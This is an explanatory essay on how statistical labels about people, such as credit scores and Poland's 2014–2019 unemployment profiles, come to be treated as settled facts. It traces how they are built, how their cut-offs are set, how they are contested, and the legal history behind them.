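# How machine-generated labels about people gain institutional authority over time

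## What does it mean for a machine's label about a person to have authority?

Lenders, courts, welfare offices and prisons keep files on people, and some entries in those files come from statistical models. An entry may be a credit score, a risk grade for a defendant, a fraud flag on a benefit claim or, more recently, an AI-drafted case note. Each begins as an estimate, but officials may over time come to treat it as a settled fact about the person. Research on how this happens draws on sociology, law and the history of statistics.

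Suppose that a woman in the United States who has never had a mortgage applies for one, and the bank turns her down because her credit score is 610. *Comment and Reply* (Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues, 2025), an exchange among five sociologists, describes where such a number comes from. One of three credit bureaus (Experian, TransUnion or Equifax) runs a formula, usually one supplied by the company FICO, on data from card companies, mortgage lenders and others. Each bureau holds slightly different data, so the woman may have three slightly different scores. The lender, or a company that buys the loan from the lender, decides what score is good enough, and the bureaus have no part in that decision. Fannie Mae, a large government-sponsored buyer of American mortgages, had six different minimums in 2025, from 620 to 720, for loans that a human underwriter assesses. Which one applies depends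 on such things as the borrower's debts relative to income and whether the interest rate is fixed. The woman's score of 610 is below all six, while a score of 650 would meet some but not others.

Her 610 is a label, meaning a category or score attached to a named person. It is based on an inference, a statement about a person that somebody, or some program, worked out from other data instead of observing it or hearing it reported. Her file reports that she paid a card bill late in March, and the claim that she will probably fall behind on a mortgage is an inference. A missed payment is the target outcome, the recorded event that the tool's makers set out to predict. The 620 is a cut-off, the score at which a person passes from one category to another. A record is an entry in a file that an institution keeps and consults when it decides about a person. The bureau's file on her consists of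 records, and the bank's note of the refusal may become another.

A label about a person has institutional authority when others act on it without checking it, so that the person has to disprove it. If a bank turns down a loan applicant because her credit score is 610, she has to show that the score is wrong or find a lender with a lower cut-off, while the bank doesn't have to show that she would default. Authority in this sense doesn't depend on accuracy, since a clerk's hunch about a customer may be right and have no authority, and a score based on somebody else's unpaid bill may have a great deal.

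### Four signs of authority

An outsider can look for authority of this kind without reading anyone's mind. Four things give it away:

1. Other people act on the label without rechecking it.
2. An official who departs from it has to give a reason, and one who follows it does not.
3. Offices other than the one that made the label use it.
4. A law or a contract refers to it.

The credit score of 610 shows all of them. Fourcade and Healy (2017) remark in *Categories All the Way Down* that few lenders would lend without a credit check. The loan officer who runs the check does not recalculate the score. Lending anyway would be an override, a decision to depart from what the tool recommends, and the officer would have to defend a loan that Fannie Mae's terms exclude. Employers and landlords look at credit scores and reports too. In *Seeing like a market*, Fourcade and Healy (2017) call this "off-label"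 use, a term they borrow from the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas, and say that it had become common by the 2010s. Finally, Fannie Mae writes minimum scores into the terms on which it buys loans from other companies.

Most labels have less authority than that. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems and the people who live under them, retell a story from the sociologist Howard Becker about an airline. When a customer was still furious after a clerk had tried to fix the problem, the clerk would call a supervisor and announce "an irate" on the line. The supervisor acted on the word without checking it, so the label had some authority, for a few minutes and inside one company. (Becker once rang the same airline, calmly declared himself an irate and got unusually quick service.)

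Race classification in apartheid South Africa is an extreme case of a label with authority. From 1950 the state assigned people to one of four main groups, and the assignment governed where they could live, work and study. More than 100,000 people formally appealed their classification, and officials rejected most of the appeals. Human officials assigned these labels without machines, but the labelled person had to disprove the label, as the mortgage applicant does. A contestation is any attempt, by the labelled person or others, to get a label corrected, removed or disregarded.

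A label can also lose its authority without any change in the people it describes. Homosexuality was once a diagnosis that justified treatment. Bowker and Star recall that the American Psychiatric Association stopped listing it as an illness in its diagnostic manual, the DSM, after gay and lesbian advocates lobbied it hard.

### Why people accept a label

Part of what it means for a label to have authority is that people stop noticing that someone made it. Bowker and Star define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some work done. An ideal system sorts by one consistent principle, has no overlapping boxes, and has a box for everything, but they found no working system that met these conditions. Someone always has to force awkward cases into a box, and the result doesn't show that this happened. Their main example is the death certificate. The national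 totals look exact, even though doctors find the form dull and clinically unimportant and have favourite causes of death that vary by region. Pathologists rarely perform autopsies, and when they do, the finding often disagrees with the code on the form.

"Really good, usable systems disappear, almost by definition", Bowker and Star write. Users stop seeing a label's provenance, meaning where it came from, when and how it was made, and with what error. A loan officer sees a three-digit credit score, but the screen doesn't show that somebody once decided what counts as a late payment and how much it should weigh. Reopening that decision would also cost money, because each new system is built on the habits and equipment of the last one, and shared standards are expensive to change. People who don't fit the system's categories, however, still see them all the time.

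This account explains why people leave a settled number alone, but it does less to explain why they trusted the number in the first place. The historian Theodore Porter argues that people rely more on numbers where they distrust one another. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) restates the thesis of his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995). "Mechanical objectivity" is objectivity that comes from following explicit rules, and it appeals to people because the rules seem to leave no room for personal judgment. A profession has to show its calculations when its position is not secure enough for it to say "trust us".

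Porter's main case concerns dams. The US Army Corps of Engineers had long defended its projects with loose claims that the benefits exceeded the costs, made to congressional committees whose members wanted projects for their own districts. A 1936 flood control act made the comparison a legal requirement. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, then attacked the Corps's figures in detail. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, measured benefits differently, and on the Kings River in California the two methods gave contradictory answers about which agency should build a large dam. The political fight lasted more than a decade and produced uniform methods, which left the engineers with less discretion. Porter calls the result "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence": people give those who calculate a part in the decision because they trust them to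 add nothing of their own.

The loan officer is in a similar position. The officer can safely tell a refused applicant "Your score was too low" because it suggests that personal feelings about her played no part. Porter doubts that rules remove judgment entirely, and argues that following a rule is always a matter of degree. Accountants make many quiet judgments behind their routine sums, and in the 1920s and 1930s leading American accountants argued that standardised figures would often mislead investors without an expert's interpretation. They largely lost that argument to regulators.

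For the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, a label's authority depends on who is speaking. *The Social Space and the Genesis of Groups* (Bourdieu, 1985) contrasts the private insult with the official title. Anyone can call a neighbour a cheat, but the neighbour can return the insult, and bystanders will suspect a grudge. An official who names someone acts as a delegate of the state, which holds what Bourdieu calls the monopoly of official naming, and everyone is presumed to agree with the name. Bourdieu also notes that the word "category" comes from a Greek verb meaning to accuse publicly.

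In *Practical Reason*, Bourdieu asks where the power of official naming starts, and who certifies a certificate. A doctor's note counts because the doctor holds a licence, and the licence counts because a licensing body had the power to grant it. This chain has to stop somewhere, and Bourdieu says it stops at the state, which acts as a kind of bank that backs every official signature.

A credit score fits this picture only in part. No official signs it. The bank relies on the bureau, which relies on a private company's formula and on records from lenders, so the chain of reliance leads partly back to the lenders. The state still plays an indirect role. Fourcade and Healy note that a legal duty on US banks, from 1970, to collect their customers' Social Security numbers helped make it possible to follow one borrower across many firms. Some labels have even less official backing. No public body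 or professional association sponsors the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, yet Fourcade and Healy find that applicants and deans alike treat it as an objective fact about legal education. A very prestigious school can occasionally ignore the ranking and rely on its reputation, but most schools cannot, and neither can a borrower with a score of 610.

### From score to category and back

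Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, the two sociologists behind several of the points above, add an account of how numbers and categories feed each other. Institutions cut a continuous score into bands, the bands become kinds of customer, and the kinds then serve as raw material for new scores. Their example is the credit limit. A bank lowers the limit on a customer's card. What she owes is now a larger share of what she may borrow, that ratio enters her credit score, and the score falls although she has done nothing. If it falls past a lender's cut-off, she changes category as well. Fourcade and Healy call the resulting position a "classification situation": a slot that shapes what people in it can buy, and at what price. (Whether people also change to fit their category, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, is a further matter.)

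Brubaker objects that scoring is an alternative to classification, not a form of it. Race and nationality sort people by what they are and apply to them in many parts of life, whereas a score measures what they have done. Lenders' cut-offs for scores vary so much that they create only "nonce-classifications", groups that exist for a single use and do not easily become a recognised kind of person.

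In a separate comment in the same exchange, Fourcade and Healy argue that sorting people into classes and scoring them as individuals are two views of the same data. They are responding to the sociologists Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman, whose 2022 article prompted both comments. That article contrasted insurance pricing, which puts people into classes, with credit scoring, which rates each person on a list of attributes. Fourcade and Healy use a table of car accidents as their example. Among women without seat belts in rural accidents, 973 were injured and 3,246 were not, a ratio of 0.30. Among men with seat belts in urban accidents, 380 were injured and 10,969 were not, a ratio of about 0.035. These figures describe classes of people and the risk for each class. A statistician can also fit a model to the same counts, give each attribute a weight, and add up the weights that apply to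 a person to get an individual score. It is also possible to get from the scores back to the classes.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not settle Brubaker's point about how people use the groups afterwards. The evidence on this looks mixed. Nobody thinks of "below Fannie Mae's fourth minimum" as a kind of person. But "subprime" is a category based largely on low scores, and lenders design products for the people in it and tell them that the expensive loan is right for them. The number itself may gain the authority that most of the cut-offs lack, because it is what the next office asks for.

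In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), Fourcade and Healy widened the argument to social life in general. They argue that digital systems rank people by their recorded behaviour and use the rankings to match them to loans, jobs and partners, and that a ranking seems deserved because it is based on what people actually did. *Every Relevant Detail*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, finds the account largely persuasive but says it never settles what is wrong with such a society. A scoring system that reproduces racial inequality is unjust for the same reason as a prejudiced clerk, but the objection that ranking leaves too little room for accident and play calls for a different remedy. In *The digitalizing process*, Chorev (2025) doubts the book's suggestion that the many scores are merging into one overall ranking of each person, since a card company and a university want to know different things.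 Chorev sees little evidence of such a merger outside China.

### Did the numbers make things worse?

On one view, labels gain authority because they displace judgment and then become hard to change. Fourcade and Healy use the term "naturalized facticity" for the way people take a score as plain fact when it rests on many layers of earlier choices. They cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie on the 2008 financial crisis, when traders who believed the ratings of bundled mortgages lost sight of how bad the individual mortgages had become. MacKenzie adds that the traders also had a financial stake in believing the ratings. Machine learning makes the layers harder to inspect, since even the engineers may be unable to say why a model learned a particular rule.

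Defenders of scoring compare it with what it replaced. American lenders used to judge applicants partly by race, sex and marital status, and a stereotype in a loan officer's head leaves no record to audit. In the early 1970s federal rules forbade using these categories, and Fourcade and Healy themselves treat the spread of credit scoring as partly an unplanned result of those rules. Porter makes a similar case about tax. Wise "accountant-kings" might set each person's bill more fairly than the tax code does, but bills would differ between districts and taxpayers would soon suspect favouritism. Chorev's reading of the credit evidence falls between those of defenders and critics. On this reading, scoring gave more people access to credit, but lenders charged riskier borrowers more, so some of the old inequality returned as a difference in price.

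The defenders also argue that staff often pay these labels little attention. Field studies of officials have mixed findings, and some do find automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Fourcade and Healy concede that before 2008 firms sometimes used credit scores as a ritual, when it suited them, and not as the designers intended. But people can disbelieve a label without disregarding it. Bowker and Star cite the anthropologist Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists often do not believe in the DSM's categories but use them anyway to communicate with one another and with their accounting departments. Their doubt changes nothing for the patient, whose file still carries the code. A judge who sets aside a risk grade and releases the defendant goes further, because the grade does not decide the outcome of that case, though it may still be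 in the file when the next official opens it.

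## How does a statistical guess become a category on someone's file?

A label usually reaches a file in six steps. The makers of a tool choose a target outcome, collect multiple-choice answers about each person, add up points for the answers, set cut-offs that divide people into groups, name the groups, and store the group's name on the person's file. Some information about the person is lost at every step, and an official who opens the file later may see only the group's name.

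From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres similarly gave every registered unemployed person one of three "profiles of assistance", which determined the kinds of help the person could ask for. The tool was a points questionnaire that used no machine learning. Journalists, a lawsuit and eventually the labour ministry itself made the questions, points and internal reports public. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, used these documents and interviews with the people involved to reconstruct who decided what.

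### Choosing what to predict

Most tools for profiling the unemployed predict something observable, usually whether a person will stay out of work for a long time. This measure ignores job quality, so someone who quickly finds a bad job counts as a success, but it lets statisticians compare the predictions with what happened.

The Polish ministry's tool was supposed to measure a hidden trait, and the ministry chose no target outcome for it to predict. The documents call this trait "employment potential" in some places and "activation potential" in others. Psychologists measure mathematical ability in a similar way, by setting exercises and treating the results as signs of the ability. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), point out that this method assumes the trait influences the answers, as mathematical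 ability affects which exercises a pupil can solve. The Polish questionnaire treated age, education and place of residence as signs of the trait, which implies that employment potential influences a person's age.

Nobody tested whether the scores measured anything. Job centre staff changed very few of the profiles, and in its reports the ministry took this lack of mass objection as good evidence for them. It acknowledged in the same reports that staff avoided making changes.

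### Fitting answers into fixed options

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight from existing records, including age, sex, education and time out of work. A counsellor filled in the other 16 after an interview. The ministry advised counsellors not to show the person the list of possible answers, so the person replied freely and the counsellor ticked the closest option.

The person's own reasons were often lost at this point. One question, about what made it hard to find work, had 22 options, and none was homelessness or a criminal record, although people kept mentioning both. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, interviewed a counsellor who ticked "too much competition" for homeless people when she thought employers were put off by their lack of an address. When she thought the problem was hygiene, she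 ticked a lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation. Conditions were lost too, so someone who would move abroad for good enough pay was recorded as either willing or unwilling to move. The ministry's regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the counsellor could tick only one.

Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and by December the average interview took 5.2 minutes. Some counsellors skipped questions when they believed they knew the answer. In a 2019 survey of 190 job centres by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, 82% of counsellors said they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, so two people with the same boxes ticked had not necessarily answered the same question. In the same survey, 61% said that at least half of the time they were given an answer that was not on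 the list.

### Adding up the points

Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant that the person was considered less employable. The software calculated two sums, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for "readiness" to enter it, multiplied them by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* gives these boundaries as total points out of a possible 155. A person with more than 22 points went into profile II, and one with more than 59 went into profile III.

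Suppose that a woman of 52 registers, and that every answer not listed here earns her 0 points.

| Entry on the questionnaire | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 50 or over | 5 | 6 |
| No more than lower-secondary education | 8 | 14 |
| No foreign language | 7 | 21 |
| Out of work for 24 months or longer | 6 | 27 |
| Lives in a village far from employers | 5 | 32 |
| Registered mainly to get health insurance | 4 | 36 |
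| Would not register if she had other insurance | 4 | 40 |
| Thinks the job centre should find her work | 7 | 47 |
| Prepared no CV or cover letter in the last month | 4 | 51 |
| Cannot say when she could start | 8 | 59 |
| Wants to work to provide for herself or her family | 1 | 60 |

Her total of 60 puts her in profile III. A man with the same answers would score 59 and stay in profile II. She would also have stayed in profile II if she had told the counsellor that she wanted to work to keep active, because that answer earned no points. Her circumstances account for 32 of the 60 points, and her motives, plans and job search account for the other 28, but the total doesn't show this breakdown.

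A team of ministry officials and job centre staff first set the points by discussion, without statistical analysis. A statistician then adjusted them to raise Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers on one scale go together. Test designers usually want an alpha above 0.7, but the ministry accepted 0.6. On the readiness scale, the adjustments raised it from 0.395 in the pilot to above 0.7. But a high alpha doesn't show that the answers have anything to do with finding a job. Speaking no foreign language carried a penalty of 7 points, compared with only 2 for being out of work for between one and two years.

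### Setting the cut-offs

A cut-off also removes information about how far a person is from the line and how uncertain the score is. A score of 60 is almost the same as 59 and very different from 150, yet 60 and 150 share a profile. Classical test theory treats every measured score as a true value plus an error. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the ministry sorted people as if their measured scores were their true values. A different counsellor could easily have put the woman in the example on the other side of the line, since the answer about when she could start was worth 8 points by itself.

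The ministry also decided how large the groups should be before it knew who would be in them. The Polish team tuned the formula on pilot data until about 20% of people fell into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III, whereas statisticians who look for natural groups in data let the sizes follow from the analysis. An internal report from 2013 justified the split by "practical, economic and strategic considerations" and by the experience of those involved. In 2015, after the law had passed, the ministry quietly retuned the formula to aim for 15%, 70% and 15%.

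For 100,000 unemployed people, the numbers are as follows.

| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 20,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Second plan | 15,000 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| Actual shares, 2015–2019 | about 2,000 | 63,000–68,000 | 29,000–35,000 |

Between the first plan and the second, each outer group shrinks by 5,000 and the middle group grows by 10,000. At least 10,000 people therefore get a new label, although nothing about them has changed. Half of them move out of profile III and can apply for training that was previously closed to them. The ministry similarly expected the change to affect more than 10% of the unemployed, which it described as hundreds of thousands of people.

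A shortage of money explains most of this. Before the reform, the law gave priority to groups that together made up about 90% of the unemployed, but in 2011 fewer than 13% received any training, subsidised job or similar programme. Increasing the funding was politically difficult. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur conclude that the ministry used the formula to shrink the priority group, first to 60% of the unemployed and later to 70%, without saying so. A decision about how many people the budget should serve was therefore recorded in each person's file as a judgement of their employability.

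In practice, profile I nearly vanished, and profile III was about twice as large as planned. The budget decision had fixed the boundaries between the profiles, but these would have produced the planned split only if the answers counsellors entered in later years had resembled the early data, and evidently they did not.

### Naming the groups and storing the name

Many tools give their groups names that sound like descriptions of people. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts, uses low, medium and high risk bands. Such names hide the probabilities behind them. In a Colorado child welfare tool, even the top score meant only a 35% chance of the outcome it predicted. The Polish profiles were identified only by number and had no probabilities behind them, so officials had to decide for themselves what each profile meant.

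In the government's official account, profile III was for people furthest from the labour market and at risk of social exclusion, but the ministry's handbook for staff described the same group as barely or not at all interested in the job centre's help. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that it made no difference whether such a person didn't want to work or was too ill to. That may well be true for planning the counsellor's day, but a sick person and an unwilling one need different things, and the "III" on file doesn't show which one a person is.

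The profile determined what help a person could get. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of programmes. Those in profile I mainly got job offers, with some extras in justified cases. Those in profile III lost access to all the regular programmes, and the special ones the law offered instead barely existed in practice. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. Profile III did have one advantage, which was that its members kept their free health insurance without having to look for work, and some of them probably wanted that.

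A stored profile can also go out of date without anyone noticing. At one job centre, counsellors met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. If a woman in profile III recovered from an illness or moved to a city, months could pass before anyone there heard about it.

### Who could change a profile

Officially, the tool only gave advice and the counsellor decided. Counsellors could accept the suggested profile without explanation, but to reject it they had to type in a justification, and the software warned them that the system registered all changes. In the first months, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, and about a third of job centres changed none. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the rate of corrections below 4%.

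The staff were less obedient than these figures suggest. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that counsellors were critical of the tool but preferred to work around it rather than correct it openly. They could steer the result by choosing which answers to tick. One strategy was to make sure homeless people ended up in profile III whatever the scoring. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that many clerks treated the computer's result as final, others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person hoped for.

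The system recorded open corrections and the reasons for them, but it had no record of when a counsellor had steered an answer. The file then presented the counsellor's judgment as the result of a calculation, and anyone who later checked how the profile was produced would have found 24 answers and a correct sum. Steering also makes the low correction rate hard to interpret. In the 2019 survey, 58% of counsellors said that they always or mostly corrected a profile that seemed wrong to them. Few profiles may have seemed wrong, or counsellors may have already prevented the wrong ones while filling in the form.

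Unemployed people had far less say in their profiles. They could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked or appeal separately against a profile, and some didn't know they had one. Anyone who refused profiling lost unemployed status for 120 days the first time, 180 the second and 270 after that.

### The case for a cut-off

Scarce help has to be rationed somehow. If there are programmes for 13 people in every 100, most people will go without under any system, and those just below the line will always look much like those just above it. The old Polish system was not obviously fairer. When nine in ten people had priority, the real choice fell to individual counsellors, and critics accused them of favouring the applicants who were easiest to place. The ministry argued that one formula for the whole country would make the criteria uniform, and it later reported that decisions varied less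 between employees. (Given how differently counsellors ran the interviews, some of that uniformity was probably only on paper.)

Outsiders can also examine a written cut-off, which they can't do with a counsellor's hunch. A borrower who falls below Fannie Mae's minimum score can look it up and argue that it should be different. This is only possible if the cut-off is published, and the Polish ministry kept its questions, points and boundaries secret. It didn't tell parliament what share of the unemployed it planned to put in each profile either. Nobody outside could ask why lacking a foreign language counted against someone more than a year without work, or whether profile III should hold 20% of the unemployed or 15%.

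The ministry justified the secrecy by saying that people would game the questionnaire. This worry has some merit, since anyone who knew that "immediately" earned 0 points and "I'm not able to tell" earned 8 would choose the first. But it doesn't apply to the points for age or education, which came from existing records, or to the planned size of each group, which no applicant could manipulate.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, asked for the formula in 2015 and sued when the ministry refused. On 5 April 2016 an administrative court in Warsaw ruled in its favour and treated the formula as public information. By then the tool had been in use for nearly two years. Most of the faults described above came to light through documents researchers obtained after the ruling.

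### The ruling and the withdrawal

According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), Panoptykon also persuaded Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to challenge the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal. The Commissioner objected, among other things, that people had no adequate way to appeal against a profile. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, a unanimous judgment of 6 June 2018, the Tribunal rejected that objection and held that the law didn't need to provide a separate appeal. But it struck down the provision that let the minister set the rules of profiling by regulation, because the constitution requires a statute for the processing of such personal data and the list of data was in the minister's regulation instead.

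The objection was procedural, and parliament could have resolved it by moving the list into the statute. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that this would not have narrowed the gap between the law and the formula. The statute required help to be appropriate to each person's needs, which courts interpreted as requiring case-by-case judgment. The formula replaced that judgment with fixed points and planned group sizes. It could hardly have been a translation of the law, because the team had a first version ready in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the statute.

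The Tribunal gave the government twelve months, and the government decided to drop profiling altogether. It gave reasons beyond the judgment in a document that the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, published with the bill. In a 2016 survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 21.4% found it hard to say. The national audit office had found that many people did not understand the questions and that the fixed list of help for each profile made the job centres less effective.

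The bill set 14 June 2019 as the end of profiling and let job centres offer any unemployed person any form of help available under the employment law. But people who were still suspended for refusing to be profiled had to wait until their suspension ran out before they could register again.

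## How did credit scores become the accepted measure of a borrower?

Poland's profiles lasted five years, and only job centres used them. American lenders have used commercial credit scores since 1958, and investors and insurers who never meet the borrower now rely on them too. Credit scores lasted and spread partly because they improved prediction. Lenders also wanted a defence against discrimination claims, the credit bureaus sold scores alongside their reports, and mortgage lenders eventually found it hard to sell a loan without a score.

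### Written judgments of character

Credit reporting began with written descriptions of borrowers. Josh Lauer's *Creditworthy* (2017), a history of US credit reporting, describes wholesale merchants who sold goods on credit to shopkeepers they had never met. In 1841 the New York merchant Lewis Tappan opened the Mercantile Agency to tell them whom to trust. Its correspondents, many of them small-town lawyers, sent in reports on local businesses, clerks copied the reports into ledgers, and merchants paid to consult them. A report might cover a shopkeeper's property, debts, drinking and reputation for honesty. Agencies later printed reference books that reduced each report to a coded rating. After the Civil War, retailers began setting up bureaus that kept files on ordinary customers.

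A merchant who refused a shopkeeper because of such a report was already acting on a label without checking it. But the report was plainly one correspondent's opinion, and a second correspondent might have written the opposite. The bureaus went on dealing in material of this kind, without statistical analysis, well into the twentieth century. Poon (2007) recounts in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* that they drew on newspapers, court proceedings and even neighbourhood gossip, and sometimes read a file out to a lender over the telephone.

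### One lender at a time

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California in 1956. Both came from operations research, the use of mathematics to improve an organisation's decisions. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a dissertation based on archives and interviews with former staff, reconstructs how they began working with lenders. They wrote to fifty large lenders to offer an "odds quoter", a device that would estimate an applicant's chance of repaying, and one lender answered. By 1958 they had installed two, one for a finance company's customers in and around St. Louis and another for its customers in Louisiana.

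The company built each scorecard, as it came to call the device, from one lender's past accounts. Analysts drove to branch offices in shopping strips, photographed old ledger cards page by page and mailed the film to California. Local women, from a roster of about two hundred, then turned the handwriting into numerical codes at home, for pay that started at seven cents a file. They had to interpret the cards, because every lender kept its books differently and the cards never said that a customer had been "three times thirty days late in nice English", as one of the women told Poon. Each scorecard depended on thousands of these interpretations, although the finished product looked mechanical.

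A score from such a card had little authority outside the shop. It showed the clerk how people with similar answers had repaid that particular lender. Another lender's card might give the same applicant a different score, and both could be right, so nobody had a reason to record the score and pass it on.

### How a scorecard works

Unlike the Polish ministry, Fair Isaac based its points on how past borrowers had repaid. Its analysts first had to define a "bad" account. Some lenders counted one missed payment, others two in twelve months or three months without paying. The analysts then sorted closed accounts into good and bad and compared what the two groups had written on their application forms. They used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measurements that best separates two groups, and turned the weights into whole numbers that a clerk could add up by hand.

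Poon reproduces a sample card from a newsletter that Fair Isaac sent to its customers in 1977. Without the card's question about years in the job, a woman applying for a loan might score as follows.

| Question | Her answer | Points | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance company loans | None | 22 | 0 to 22 |
| Department store accounts | One | 15 | 10 to 26 |
| Years at address | Five | 38 | 30 to 42 |
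| Bank account | Checking only | 28 | 10 to 34 |
| Monthly income | $900 | 47 | 30 to 59 |
| Worst rating at the credit bureau | One bad rating | −13 | −40 to 16 |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | Two | −2 | −10 to 10 |
| **Total** | | **135** | |

She would have had 164 points without the one bad rating at the bureau. That rating lowers her score by more than having no bank account would have.

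The lender still has to choose a cut-off, and for this it goes back to the old accounts. Suppose that it scores 1,000 good accounts and 100 bad ones with the new card, and that it earns $100 on a good account and loses $1,000 on a bad one. (These figures are invented.)

| Score | Good accounts | Bad accounts | Good accounts per bad one | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | −$30,000 |
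| 120–139 | 200 | 30 | 6.7 | −$10,000 |
| 140–159 | 300 | 20 | 15 | +$10,000 |
| 160 or more | 400 | 10 | 40 | +$30,000 |

The lender breaks even at ten good accounts for each bad one, so it sets the cut-off at 140 and turns the woman down. Yet 200 of the 230 past customers in her score band, or 87%, repaid. If a bad account cost the lender only $500, it would break even at five to one, the cut-off would drop to 120, and she would get the loan. So the cut-off depends on the lender's costs as well as on how often borrowers repay.

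The method also relies on incomplete data, because a lender's files show how accepted applicants behaved but not how the people it rejected would have. Fair Isaac tried to fill this gap by estimating how the rejected applicants would have repaid and adding these estimates to the real data.

### Shelter in the law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lending discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. The law looked like a threat to scoring. A Federal Trade Commission official had told Congress that Household Finance had a points system that could give seven points to a white applicant, four to one of Spanish origin and none to a Black one. Household Finance replied that the system was an experimental guide, built by an outside company and dropped in 1970. Poon identifies that company as Fair Isaac.

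Fair Isaac's founders disliked racial prejudice and thought data was the best way to fight it. When a Household executive said he had a feeling that Black customers paid less reliably, other things being equal, Isaac had two sets of scorecards built, one with race and one without. They performed equally well, and the company's boss gave in. Poon points out that the test was weaker than it looked because the data covered only people whom Household had already accepted. If its staff had held Black applicants to a higher standard, those who got through would have repaid as well as the white customers.

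Bill Fair told a Senate subcommittee in 1978 that lenders should be free to use any factor that predicted repayment. When a senator asked whether this included race, he said yes. He argued that removing information from a scorecard makes it less accurate and hides the policy behind the change. He said that if Congress wanted lenders to accept more women or more Black applicants, it should name a percentage and lenders would comply, but Congress did not take up the idea.

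It did not ban scoring either. Regulation B, the rules that the Federal Reserve wrote to carry out the Act, gave one type of scoring a legal definition. A system counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

1. Its makers compared creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. They built it to evaluate applicants for the lender's legitimate business purposes.
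3. They developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it from time to time and adjusts it when necessary.

The direct benefit of meeting this definition is small. A system that meets it may use age as a predictive factor, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over, while a loan officer who relies on judgment has much less freedom to consider age.

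The indirect reward for scoring was larger and came from the effects test, a procedure that courts and regulators borrowed from employment law. A complainant shows that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, the lender answers that the practice is related to creditworthiness, and the complainant may then propose a less harmful alternative that works equally well. Lenders with scorecards had statistics ready for this argument, unlike those that relied on loan officers' impressions. In 1976 a lawyer writing in the American Bankers Association's magazine advised banks that if they did not yet score consumer loans they "had better start doing so – fast, and well". The lawyer also warned that a badly built scorecard could get a bank sued. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, said that where a lender decides by score alone, two applicants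 with different scores are not "similarly situated", so treating them differently is not disparate treatment.

A national commission praised credit scoring in 1972 but opposed making it compulsory, because a custom scorecard cost about $32,000 to develop and small lenders could not afford it. The US Commission on Civil Rights wanted lenders to judge people individually, without statistical findings. Poon argues that the law helped scoring indirectly by demanding consistency, which a scorecard can demonstrate and a loan officer usually can't. The price of a scorecard therefore became a cost of complying with the law. Fair estimated in 1978 that lenders already used scores in 20 to 30 percent of their decisions on credit applications.

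### One scale for three bureaus

For years Fair Isaac had advertised its scorecards partly as a way to avoid buying credit reports, which cost two or three dollars each. But around 1980 it built scorecards that used only credit bureau data. Banks used them at first to choose who would get unsolicited credit card offers. Fair Isaac built the next version on a general sample from a bureau instead of a bank's own files, and installed it in the bureau's computers. A new or small lender could now use scoring without paying for a custom model.

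The general-purpose score now called FICO followed in 1989, and by 1991 Fair Isaac had a scorecard running at each of the three national bureaus. Another firm had already invented the bureau score. According to Poon, Fair Isaac's advantage came from its decision to adjust its scores so that a given number stood for the same risk at all three bureaus, even though each held different data and needed its own formula.

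A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that 660 means 15 good accounts for every bad one, and that every 20 points doubles those odds:

score = 660 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 15)

A borrower with 30 to 1 odds of repaying scores 680, and one with 60 to 1 odds scores 700. Odds of 15 to 1 may correspond to 150 raw points in one bureau's formula and 170 in another's, but both bureaus will report 660, so a lender can switch bureaus and keep its cut-offs. Two firms that know nothing about each other's customers can also agree on a price for loans to people who score 700, because the score has become a common unit.

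Poon sees an important change in how people understood risk. Under the old scorecards, risk was specific to a particular lender's experience, and an applicant had as many scores as there were lenders with scorecards. Once every lender saw nearly the same number, risk came to look like a trait of the borrower. If the three bureaus gave slightly different scores, people could mistake the differences for errors in measuring that trait, even though each score came from a separate model.

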